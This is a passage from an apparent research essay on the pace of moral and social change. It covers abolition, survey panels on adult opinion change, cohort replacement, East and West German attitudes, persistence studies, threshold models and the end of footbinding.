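A list of successful reforms can also make change seem to be speeding up when it isn't, because recent movements can be on the list only if they succeeded quickly. A movement that began in 1970, for example, must have succeeded within 56 years. If reforms had always been equally likely to take anything from 0 to 150 years, those that began in 1700 would have taken 75 years on average. Those that began in 1970 and have already succeeded would have taken 28 years on average, and nearly two-thirds of the movements from that year would not yet have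 succeeded. The thirty years that same-sex marriage took is therefore about what one would expect even if reform had not sped up.

A fair test would need a list of every movement that began in each period, including those that failed, which would be very hard to compile. Some failures are easy to find. British vegetarians founded a national society in 1847, the year before the Seneca Falls convention. No country has since banned killing animals for food, and the practice has grown enormously. MacAskill notes in *Better Futures* (2025), a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. If most countries ban meat in 2100, historians will probably trace the campaign to 1847 or earlier and cite it as a reform that took more than 250 years.

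Prohibition shows how success affects which reforms people count as moral. Americans founded a national temperance society in 1826, and many of its supporters also opposed slavery. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union led New Zealand's campaign for women's suffrage. These reformers saw a ban on alcohol as part of the same improvement of society as abolition and women's suffrage, and they meant it to protect wives and children from drunken men. The United States added Prohibition to its constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Because it failed, lists of moral progress seldom include it, so the reforms they do include look more alike and more permanent than reforms in general have been.

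The spread of these reforms from country to country gives only weak evidence of acceleration. In the 24 years after New Zealand's law, about seven countries gave women the vote, counting Iceland, which at first included only women over 40. In the 24 years after the Dutch law, 38 countries allowed same-sex marriage. As a share of all countries, that is a rise from roughly 14 to 19 percent, because there were only about fifty independent states in 1917 and there are almost 200 now.

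Later movements borrow from earlier ones, which is still a good reason to expect some acceleration. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the women's rights movement learned a great deal from antislavery, and that the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. He calls this a chain reaction. The later reforms also cost their opponents less. Same-sex marriage took no one's property, whereas British slaveholders held out for compensation that the government had to borrow to pay. Any speed-up may therefore be partly due to societies having taken up the most expensive reform first. If the next reform is an end to meat, it will also be expensive.

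### Was abolition likely to happen anyway?

Whether people can speed up a reform depends partly on what would have happened without those who fought for it. Historians have argued about this most in the case of abolition.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. If so, abolition was already becoming easier to achieve when campaigners pressed for it. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) disputed the claim about profits, arguing that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament acted against it. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that the book had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis. Wyman-McCarthy considers the part about free-market ideas more enduring, because it led historians to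 look for links between antislavery and wider changes in society.

A newer economic account does not depend on falling profits. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery and the slave trade between 1788 and 1833, and found that petitioning rose with industrialisation. They argue that industry gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and were already inclined to support it. Only one manufacturer in the Parliament of 1833 had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests. If they are right, reformers can speed up reform by strengthening groups that have no stake in the old order, and anything else that helps such groups gain power sooner would also speed it up.

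This evidence covers where support was strongest once a campaign existed, so it can't show that there would have been a campaign without the Quakers. Figueroa and Fouka's own data suggest that the Quakers mattered. Among prominent men of the time, being a Quaker predicted membership of the 1787 society even more strongly than being a manufacturer did.

Brown thinks that neither economic nor cultural trends made abolition likely. He told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He doubts that machines would have ended it either, since societies have also used slaves as servants, soldiers, officials and sexual victims. He does not accept that growing wealth makes people more humane, because the richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. He finds it most persuasive that the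 movement had no precedent and that almost nobody had imagined it beforehand.

Dozens of countries abolished slavery within a century, but they did not do so independently. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without the example or the force of the British Empire, which after 1815 used its navy and diplomats against other nations' slave trades. He overstates this a little, since France and Haiti acted before Britain did. But if one powerful country pushed most of the others, their agreement is much weaker evidence that abolition was bound to come.

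Brown has stated his view more strongly in some places than in others. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he declines to call the worldwide consensus unlikely or highly contingent, and rejects only the idea that it was a natural part of modernisation. He also says there that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, which leaves open whether it would have ended later. Over millions of years, all that might matter is whether slavery ended at all, but a delay of seventy years is very large over one or two centuries, and would have meant two or three more generations living and dying in slavery.

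The philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Wyman-McCarthy, Brown stresses the peculiar circumstances that followed the loss of America, while MacAskill puts more weight on the activists' choices. Both think the circumstances and the choices were necessary. MacAskill describes the period as a moment of plasticity, when values were unsettled and history could have gone several ways.

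On this view, a few dozen organised people can bring a reform forward by decades if they are ready when an opening comes. If they miss it, they cannot easily create another. Better arguments would do little by themselves, because the main obstacle was getting people who already disapproved of slavery to act. Brown thinks nearly every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered as much to him as ending slavery. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's chief organiser, wanted to make a name for himself. Someone who hopes to hurry a reform therefore has to make it useful to people with influence, which depends more on politics and timing than on moral insight.

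The philosopher Hanno Sauer is more hopeful about the general direction of change. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that certain mechanisms push societies towards moral improvement more or less reliably, though he doesn't think progress is inevitable or will end in perfection. For example, people try new ways of living and show that an old prohibition was unnecessary, or science discredits a belief that some group is inferior. Institutions then preserve these gains, so each generation can start where the last one stopped.

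Sauer's (2025) most striking evidence in *Trust the Process* is that some reforms now seem irreversible. It is hard to imagine Denmark, for example, bringing back slavery. He proposes a test, adapted from John Stuart Mill, of asking people who have tried both arrangements which one they prefer, and he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. But Napoleon's France did bring it back, and Nazi Germany put millions of foreigners to forced labour. Sauer could answer that small ruling groups made these decisions and that the victims never agreed to them. He makes much the same point about past slaveholding societies, where the slaves plainly did not think slavery was fine. That answer would defend his claim about what people prefer, but because small ruling groups often decide what societies do, it weakens the claim that societies will not reverse these reforms.

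MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a different objection in *Better Futures*. Modern people got their values from the same history they are judging, so history will naturally seem to have moved towards those values. The spread of liberal values may have been a single large shift that could have gone another way. Or these values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because trade and the fear of war reward conformity. In each case, past improvement would give little reason to expect more. Sauer replies that the change was not arbitrary, because later views grew out of earlier ones through argument and experience, as modern physics grew out of older beliefs about nature. This is a fair description of the Quakers' long debate, but a weaker one of Brazil, which stopped importing slaves when foreign warships appeared in its harbours.

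If Sauer is right, reformers can speed up change by removing whatever blocks these mechanisms and by letting people try more ways of living. Some of the process would still take generations, because on his account it works through what each generation passes on to the next. He doesn't say how fast change would be. He admits that anyone who holds such a view should be able to explain why abolition did not come earlier, and says only that every other theory of social change has the same difficulty. Slavery existed for thousands of years before anyone organised to end it everywhere, so a bias towards improvement could be real but too weak to matter much within two centuries.

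## Why do people's values change slowly?

A society's average opinion can change because its members change their minds, or because they die and younger people with different views replace them. The second process, called cohort replacement, can happen only as fast as generations turn over, so the speed of moral change depends heavily on how often adults change their minds.

Sociologists have two models of how adults' views change over time. Under active updating, a person who encounters new information or new people changes her view and keeps the new one until something else changes it. Under settled dispositions, she has a baseline that she formed when young, and events and moods move her answers away from it only temporarily. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote the two models as equations, where y(t) is her answer to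 a survey question at time t, U is her baseline, and v(t) is whatever influences her that day.

- Active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)
- Settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

In the first equation, each influence lasts because it becomes part of the next starting point, whereas in the second it has disappeared by the next interview. A settled disposition can be weak, since someone who hardly cares about a question may give a different answer every time without their answers tending to shift in any direction.

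Telling the models apart takes at least three interviews with the same person. If people update, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, because it already includes whatever changed in between. If they are settled, the first two answers are equally good guides, and the best forecast is their average. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted

y(3) = α + φβ·y(2) + (1 − φ)β·y(1)

where β measures how predictable the third answer is at all, and φ is the share of the weight that falls on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 mean more updating.

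### What happens when interviewers come back

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, its interviewers questioned three groups of people, each three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40 percent, and weak evidence on most of the others. For the majority of all questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

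One question was whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If every switch had been a slip or a passing mood, about half of them, or 129, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 as the number who changed their minds for good, which is under 1 percent of the sample. That is somewhat too low, because some of the 129 would also have changed their minds for good. The total would also be 147 if 37 people had truly changed their minds and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, but 37 people are still only 1.6 percent of the sample.

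By Kiley and Vaisey's count, on most questions less than 1 percent of the sample changed their views lastingly, and the share was never above 5 percent. Views on gender, race, family and civil liberties were among the most settled. On 14 questions, younger adults updated more than older ones. After the age of 30, for example, people showed no sign of changing whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. On eight questions, older adults updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about until they have to.

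Lasting change was more common in behaviour than in opinion. People who started going to church, joined a party or bought a gun tended to stay changed, helped by outside influences such as friends who expected to see them next Sunday. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had the highest φ of all, but this was hardly a change of values, because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush during the survey and people were judging a different president.

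Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same 183 questions with a new method that used all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated the three groups separately, which gave 536 sets of data. If people update, answers two years apart should resemble each other more than answers four years apart, whereas the interval should make no difference if people are settled. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of the data sets and the updating model in 16 percent, and neither clearly fitted better in the rest. The updating model fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars rather than moral opinions.

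Gay rights were the main exception in the 2020 study, where answers to all six questions on the subject showed updating. During those years, Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage, as did a number of Republicans, and the issue was constantly in the news. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that adults will revise a moral view when an issue is prominent enough and leaders change sides. They add that only a few issues can be prominent at once, so only a few can move this way at any one time. If they are right, public argument can't speed up change on every moral question at once, though private conversation with a persuasive AI system might not have the same limit.

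### Longer panels and small changes

Four years is a short time in which to detect a change in someone's values. Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits from six long-running panels in five countries. Lersch fitted a straight line, which could slope up or down, to each person's responses over the years, instead of testing whether each change lasted until the next interview. He found that adults keep changing in lasting ways, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

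In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues found that sloping lines fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures and flat ones for 112, and that the average person moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If everyone moved the same way, support on an evenly split yes-or-no question would shift by about three percentage points a decade, going from 50 to 66 percent after sixty years. So a drift that a four-year study can barely detect could give a reform a comfortable majority within a lifetime, provided that people's changes did not cancel out.

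Edelmann and colleagues wanted to know how much of the difference between people comes from change during adulthood. For 609 survey items, including those from both earlier projects, they split the variation in answers into stable differences between people, D, lasting change within people, C, and a remainder made up of error and passing moods. They then calculated

ω = C / (C + D)

The median ω was 0.094 and the highest for any item was 0.26, so lasting change typically accounted for about 9 percent of the systematic variation. That is not the share for adulthood as a whole, because a panel covers only part of a life and D includes anything that changed people before their first interview.

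A low ω is also compatible with a large social change, because ω measures differences between people better than it measures changes in the average. If every adult in a country becomes more favourable to a reform by the same small amount, the differences between them stay the same, but the reform may now pass. Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that even a two-point change in support for gay marriage can have massive effects. Kiley and Vaisey point out that their φ test has a related weakness, because a shift that moves everyone in the same direction changes the constant α but not φ.

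Panels can't easily show how many people have changed their views, either. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) write the average change as R × S × D, where R is the share of people who change, S is how far they move, and D is the balance between those who move up and those who move down. They ran a million simulations of American opinion on legalising marijuana and kept the 911 that came closest to the real answers. To fit the data, most of the change had to be towards legalisation, but many people moving a little fitted as well as a few moving a long way. Someone trying to speed up a reform would want to know which happened, because the first suggests a general shift in mood and the second suggests a minority who were open to conversion.

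### How fast can one generation replace another?

Suppose that all adults live for 60 years after turning 18, that every yearly cohort is the same size, and that nobody ever changes her mind. Existing adults support some reform at 20 percent. From now on, everyone who turns 18 supports it at 80 percent. Each year one-sixtieth of the adult population dies and the same number of new adults arrive, so after t years support is

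20 + 60 × (t / 60) percent

or simply 20 + t. It reaches half after 30 years and levels off at 80 percent after 60. If adults lived for 130 years after turning 18, the same change would be spread over 130 years, and support would reach half only after 65.

The jump from 20 to 80 percent between one cohort and the next is unrealistic. The table shows how many years support takes to reach 50 percent under this assumption and three others.

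| Assumption | 60 adult years | 130 adult years |
|---|---|---|
| New adults support the reform at 80 percent | 30 | 65 |
| The same, but new cohorts are half the size of old ones | 40 | 87 |
| Support among new adults climbs from 20 to 80 percent over 60 years | 60 | 95 |
| New adults at 80 percent, and 1 percent of remaining opponents convert each year | About 20 | About 30 |

Replacement is slower when birth rates fall or when young people's views change only gradually. If nobody ever changes their mind, doubling the length of adult life doubles the wait, which is one reason some people fear that life extension could help lock values in. The last row shows that if just one opponent in a hundred is won over each year and never goes back, the wait shrinks by a third with ordinary lifespans and by more than half with long ones. Longer lives would therefore delay reform much less in a society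 where people sometimes change their minds.

A reform may not be adopted even when most people support it. In the 60-year example, the oldest members of the supportive generation are only 48 when support reaches 50%. If the people in charge are usually over 60, few of them will belong to that generation for another twelve years.

If adult life lasts 60 years, about one-sixtieth of adults are replaced each year, so cohort replacement can shift opinion by at most about 1.7 percentage points a year. It reaches that rate only if everyone who dies was an opponent and every new adult is a supporter. Any faster change must involve people changing their minds or a change in who takes part.

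Among Swiss men who voted, support for women's suffrage rose by more than 30 points between the referendums of 1959 and 1971. Cohort replacement could have supplied at most 20. Some of the difference may be due to who turned out to vote, but many men must have changed their minds. American support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022, when replacement could have supplied at most 43. If the gap between generations was 60 points, the generous figure used above, replacement would account for 26 of the 44 points and people changing their minds for the other 18.

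Opinion on marijuana is a harder case for Kiley and Vaisey, who found only weak updating on the question and concluded that cohort replacement had been the main cause of change. But according to Keskintürk and colleagues, support for legalisation rose from roughly 35 percent in 2006 to nearly 60 percent less than ten years later. Even under impossible assumptions, cohort replacement could add at most 17 points in ten years, and a 60-point gap between generations would add only 10. Most of the rise must have come from adults who changed their minds, and the most likely reason the test missed them is that so many moved in the same direction.

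Cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, explains slower changes much better than faster ones. In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85 percent of that change to cohort replacement. He thinks most cultural change today happens this way, although a prominent issue such as gay rights can be an exception.

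How a change came about also affects how easily it can reverse. People who changed their minds within a few years can change them back just as quickly. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by 18 points between 2022 and 2026. That is far more than four years of deaths could explain, so either Republicans changed their minds or supporters stopped calling themselves Republicans. A view that has spread by cohort replacement is less likely to reverse, because the people who hold it grew up with it and will mostly keep it until they die.

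Nobody knows exactly why adults' views settle. Vaisey leaves open whether the cause is developmental (something about how people mature) or institutional. If the cause is ageing brains, a treatment that kept brains young might also keep people open to new views. But if jobs, marriages, churches and friends are the cause, a person of 120 in perfect health could be as set in their views as anyone. There is a little evidence that age isn't the only factor. On more than 80 percent of the General Social Survey questions, Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change mattered less among college graduates than among other people. They suggest that college may fix people's views, though graduates also differ from others in class, age and much else.

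Vaisey also asks whether more openness would always be better. Older cohorts may steady a society by stopping it from adapting too closely to recent events. If everyone changed their views quickly, a country might go through many more episodes like Prohibition.

### East and West Germany after reunification

German reunification was close to an experiment on how long values outlast the institutions that formed them. From the late 1940s until 1990, East Germans lived under communism and West Germans under capitalism. Then the East adopted the West's constitution, currency and welfare system almost at once. If people adjust to the institutions around them, East Germans' opinions should soon have moved toward those of West Germans.

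In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2005), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans' views on the role of the state. They used a large household survey that included questions on who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say this was mostly or entirely the state's job. By 2002, the gaps had narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that they would close completely in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years according to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006).

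This forecast assumed that opinions would keep converging at the same speed, and they did not. When interviewers asked the questions again in 2017, 27 years after reunification, the gap on support for the unemployed had continued to close and was on course to vanish by about 2025. But the gap on support for the sick was still 9.8 points, having narrowed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close. The gap on support in old age would take 144 years, and the gap on support for people who need care would take 208. These three projections are very uncertain, because the narrowing after 2002 was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Still, they show that extrapolating five years of change in a straight line can be badly misleading.

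Most of the later convergence came from cohort replacement. Between 2002 and 2017, the East-West gap on unemployment shrank by 6.8 points in the full sample, but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. In the earlier period, individuals had also changed their views. Many East Germans seem to have adjusted fairly quickly in the first decade or so and then stopped. West Germans also became more favourable to the state over the twenty years, which accounts for part of the convergence.

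Cohort replacement changes values slowly here because parents pass their views on to their children. Among Germans born between 1990 and 1999, none of whom lived under communism, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and old people. Their own birthplace made no clear difference. The estimates imply gaps of roughly 15 points, about as large as the gap among adults in 1997, but they come from fewer than 900 people and have wide margins of error. On the other three questions, the effect of having an East German parent was small or too uncertain to support a conclusion. Parents' opinions predicted their children's on all five questions, in both East and West.

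The economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann questioned this experiment in 2020. They argued that East and West Germany already differed before the division, and that the people who left the East before 1961 were not typical of those who stayed. That might explain a gap, but not why it is widest among older people, who spent longest under the two systems. NBER reports that about a third of the original difference arose because the East had become poorer and gained more from redistribution. The sociologist Stefan Svallfors, using another survey that ran from 1990 to 2006, found that East German attitudes to state intervention quickly converged with West German ones, and that the young did not differ at all. So the gap's persistence depends partly on which questions people are asked.

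Still, the German case suggests that the two-generation example was optimistic, because it assumed that new adults hold views quite unlike their parents'. Suppose instead that each 30-year generation inherits half of the difference between two groups. A gap of 15 points would then fall to 7.5 after one generation, just under 4 after two and under 2 after three. After a century it would be hard to detect, but some of it would remain after everyone who saw the institutions that caused it had died.

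### Can attitudes last for centuries?

Some economists claim to have found attitudes that last much longer than this. In 2011 Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon reported that Africans whose ancestors' ethnic groups suffered most from slave raiding are less trusting today. The next year Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported that German towns where people massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi party.

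Nearly six hundred years is about twenty generations. If each generation inherited half of a difference in antisemitism from the one before, about a millionth of it would remain. For even an eighth to survive, each would have to inherit about 90 percent. Either families and towns passed on antisemitism almost intact, or something besides upbringing, such as local churches or festivals, kept it alive, or the connection is partly an illusion.

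The economist Morgan Kelly suspects that many findings of this kind are illusions. He points out that neighbouring places are alike in almost everything, so rainfall, religion, income and trust all tend to change gradually across a map. Any two such maps have a fair chance of lining up, just as any two quantities that rise over time will seem related. A researcher with data on 500 towns may think she has 500 separate pieces of evidence when she has only a few dozen, because the data from each town are mostly predictable from its neighbours. Her standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an estimate, will then be far too small.

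Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals by replacing their historical variable with random noise in which nearby places had similar values. In most cases, the noise often explained the modern data better than the real history did. When he instead kept the history and replaced the modern outcome with noise, the history could still "explain" the noise at high levels of significance.

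Very strong results should have been a warning, because it would be surprising if a medieval event predicted modern opinion so precisely when so much had happened in between. The t statistic divides an estimate by its standard error, and researchers usually accept anything above about 2. The slides *Understanding persistence* (2020) report that, in a set of 25 studies, 14 had a t above 3.3 and six had one above 5.1, which chance alone should produce less than once in a million tries.

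Kelly later proposed that a historical variable should count as significant only if it outperforms noise with the same spatial pattern. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) developed this into two tests, one using artificial causes and the other artificial outcomes.

A persistence study can survive this criticism if it has evidence besides two similar maps. Voigtländer and Voth found that antisemitism persisted less in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This makes sense if residents were handing down an attitude, because newcomers would dilute it, but there is no obvious reason an accident of geography would produce the same pattern. Nunn and Wantchekon found that most of the effect on trust worked through people's own beliefs and norms rather than the quality of the institutions around them. These findings make the two studies more credible than a correlation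 alone would, but they don't remove the problem, because they also come from places that resemble their neighbours.

Even if both findings are right, they are about differences between places, and a town can keep its position relative to others while the whole country changes. Germany emancipated its Jews in the nineteenth century, murdered them in the twentieth, and has since made Holocaust denial a crime. Those changes were much greater than any lasting difference between German towns. Differences that persist for centuries are therefore weak evidence that a society's values will stay the same for the next two hundred years.

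### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. If he was right, people can hardly be expected to change their moral views more readily than scientists change their scientific ones, since scientists have better evidence than moral reformers do and their profession rewards them for being right.

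Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that earlier direct tests found little support for Planck's idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. In their own study, they looked instead at ordinary progress in biomedicine, where no single discovery forces everyone to abandon their old views.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 12,935 elite American life scientists and picked out the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares the words and subject labels of articles to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had worked. They then compared each subfield, before and after the death, with similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive, which removes trends that affected biomedicine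 as a whole. Because 41 percent of the deaths were sudden, many of the scientists' colleagues had no chance to prepare for them.

After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. In the earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6 percent on average. The additional articles drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Their authors came from other fields and were not the star's old rivals.

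The deaths of star scientists did open the way for new ideas, but not for the reason Planck gave. He described opponents who hear the case for a new truth and refuse to accept it. In biomedicine, outsiders with a new approach mostly stayed away while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars used grants or editorial posts to keep them out. The prospect of challenging someone so eminent seems to have been enough to deter them. Something similar may happen with morals, where people who privately doubt a custom often keep quiet in front of their elders. The delay in that case comes from deference, and it could end without anyone dying if the elders retired or the doubters learned how many others agreed with them.

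The increase of 8.6 percent is modest, and it shows only that fields changed direction, not how much sooner an idea arrived. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other sciences, let alone to society at large. But they found that fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's surviving close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals, which suggests that waiting for a generation to die may not be enough.

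## Why do institutions change slowly, and when do they change suddenly?

People can keep following a rule long after many of them have stopped believing in it. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) cites a missionary in China who reported in 1865 that some parents thought it useless to bind their daughters' feet but did it anyway so that the girls could marry properly. These parents needed no persuading, and replacing them with younger ones would have done little good while the marriage market stayed the same.

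### Four causes of delay

Footbinding lasted partly because a family that gave it up alone put its daughter at a disadvantage. If every family had given it up at once, no daughter would have been disadvantaged.

Reform is also slow when the people who benefit from a rule can block its repeal. In the eighteenth century, many members of the British House of Commons sat for "rotten boroughs", which had so few voters that a landowner could choose the member. In 1785 the prime minister, William Pitt, proposed to abolish 36 and pay compensation, but the Commons rejected the plan. Parliament abolished 56 in 1832, after riots and after the king had agreed to create enough new lords to outvote the opponents.

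Institutions also change slowly because rules depend on other rules and on customs. India's constitution of 1950 abolished untouchability, the treatment of some castes as polluting. In a national survey in 2011 and 2012, about 27 percent of households still admitted to practising it. Such a ban needs police who act on complaints and neighbours willing to testify, and a constitution can't supply either.

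Finally, elections, courts and treaties run on fixed schedules. The United States constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and ruled out amending that clause any earlier. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) mentions a Bolivian constitution of 1828 that forbade any amendment for ten years.

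### Fast-moving and slow-moving institutions

In *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004), the economist Gérard Roland explains why some institutions change in jumps and others gradually. Political institutions can change almost overnight, because a government or a revolutionary assembly can order the change. Social norms usually change slowly and continuously, because no authority can decide what people will think proper. Law falls in between. A parliament can change a single law in a day, but a legal system works only if people accept it and expect others to obey it. Williamson's levels differ in how often they change, and Roland explains this by whether anyone can order the change.

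Roland compares the two kinds of institution to an earthquake, in which pressure builds slowly along a fault and then reshapes the landscape in minutes. Similarly, customs and beliefs drift until they no longer fit the political rules, and the rules then change suddenly. The comparison works only if customs keep moving, since customs that never changed would put no new strain on the rules. The comparison also implies that a long period without formal change is poor evidence that nothing is happening.

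Roland argues that concentrated power makes political change rare and abrupt, because rulers have more to lose and more means of resisting. He contrasts England, where the king had to share power with the lords and the system changed gradually, with France, where an absolute monarchy lasted until the revolution of 1789. This somewhat understates the upheaval in England, which fought a civil war and beheaded its king in 1649. But the general argument is plausible, and it implies that a government can delay change for a long time without making the eventual change any smaller.

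Roland also expects rules copied from abroad to fail often, because they come without the customs that made them work. His main evidence is that European institutions worked well in colonies where Europeans settled and badly in most of Africa. This evidence is weak because the colonies differed in many other ways, including how brutally the colonisers treated the people already living there.

### How one small change can complete a stalled reform

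When nobody gains by changing alone, the outcome can depend on very small differences between people. Granovetter (1978) showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* with an imaginary crowd on the verge of a riot, and the same arithmetic applies to a custom.

Suppose that a village has 100 families and that each will give up footbinding once a certain number of others, its threshold, have done so. One family has a threshold of 0, so it will stop whatever the others do. Two families have a threshold of 2. The other 97 have thresholds from 3 to 99, with one family at each number.

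1. The family with a threshold of 0 stops.
2. Every other family is waiting to see at least two others stop, so the reform stalls with one family out of 100.
3. Now lower the threshold of one family from 2 to 1. It joins the first family, which makes two.
4. Two are enough for the family with a threshold of 2, three are enough for the next, and the reform continues until all 100 families have stopped.

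The average threshold in the two villages is 49.51 and 49.50. No opinion survey could tell them apart, yet one keeps the custom and the other abandons it completely. In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have switched by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and change stops at the first level where F(r) = r.

Real people don't follow thresholds this exactly, which makes small gaps between thresholds easier to cross. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed rule with a probability. A person becomes more likely to switch as the number of others who have switched approaches her threshold, and she can also switch back. At one level of randomness they used, a family waiting for two others has a 45 percent chance of going ahead when it has seen only one. Most of the unpredictability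 in Granovetter's example disappeared at that level.

A wide gap between thresholds is harder to cross by chance, but families can cross it by agreement. Suppose that ten families have thresholds from 0 to 9, sixteen have a threshold of 25, and the other 74 have thresholds from 26 to 99. The reform stalls at ten families. If the sixteen promise one another to stop on the same day, each of them will have the 25 others it requires. That makes 26 families, which is enough for the next one to stop, and the rest of the village follows, even though no family's threshold has changed.

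### The end of footbinding

Mackie thinks this is roughly how footbinding ended. The custom had begun at the imperial court by about the eleventh century and spread down the social scale. By 1835 it affected between 50 and 80 percent of women, depending on the place. Mothers or other women bent a girl's toes under her foot when she was about six and bandaged the foot tightly for years. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish the custom in 1665 but failed, despite severe penalties.

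In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. They took the idea from the pledges of the American campaign against alcohol. The promise about sons was essential, because it guaranteed that girls with natural feet would have someone to marry. Reformers also publicised the harm done by foot-binding and told people that the rest of the world did not practise it. In Mackie's model, spreading this information lowers the number of families that have to switch before everyone else follows, so a society that is too small to start that change at first may later be large enough.

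Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures probably describe girls who reached the age of binding around those dates, since most women with bound feet in 1899 would still have been alive twenty years later. Even so, a custom about a thousand years old ended there within a generation.

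Later researchers have given more weight to economics. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed about 1,800 elderly women in rural China. Girls began spinning yarn at six or seven, about the age when their mothers bound their feet. According to Bossen, binding made them sit still and work (CNN, 2017). Bossen and Gates found that footbinding died out when factory cloth destroyed the value of this handwork.

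Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed surveys of more than 7,000 women and likewise found that girls who did handwork for money were more likely to have bound feet. Girls who had heard of the government's ban were no less likely to have bound feet. Earlier research on the same women found that, for most of them, binding made no significant difference to whether they married or whether they married into a richer family. This is a problem for Mackie's account, though the account requires only that parents believed binding made a difference. It is a bigger problem that women still believed this after the custom had ended.

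The evidence about handwork also has weaknesses. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022) points out that two teams got different results from much the same data on Sichuan. Bossen and Gates found that girls who did commercial handwork were about 2.5 times as likely to have bound feet, while Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found almost no difference. Girls with bound feet also did not spin more yarn per day, although one would expect them to if the purpose of binding was to keep them at work.

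Taiwan is a better test because the moral campaign began there a decade before the economic change. Japan took over the island in 1895 and sponsored a campaign against footbinding, but did not ban the practice until 1915. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) uses census data on the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group. By 1905, about 55 percent of girls aged 11 to 15 had bound feet, compared with 75 to 80 percent of women over 30, so the campaign had apparently persuaded many parents not to bind their daughters' feet. But fewer than 1 percent of the women whose feet had been bound had unbound them.

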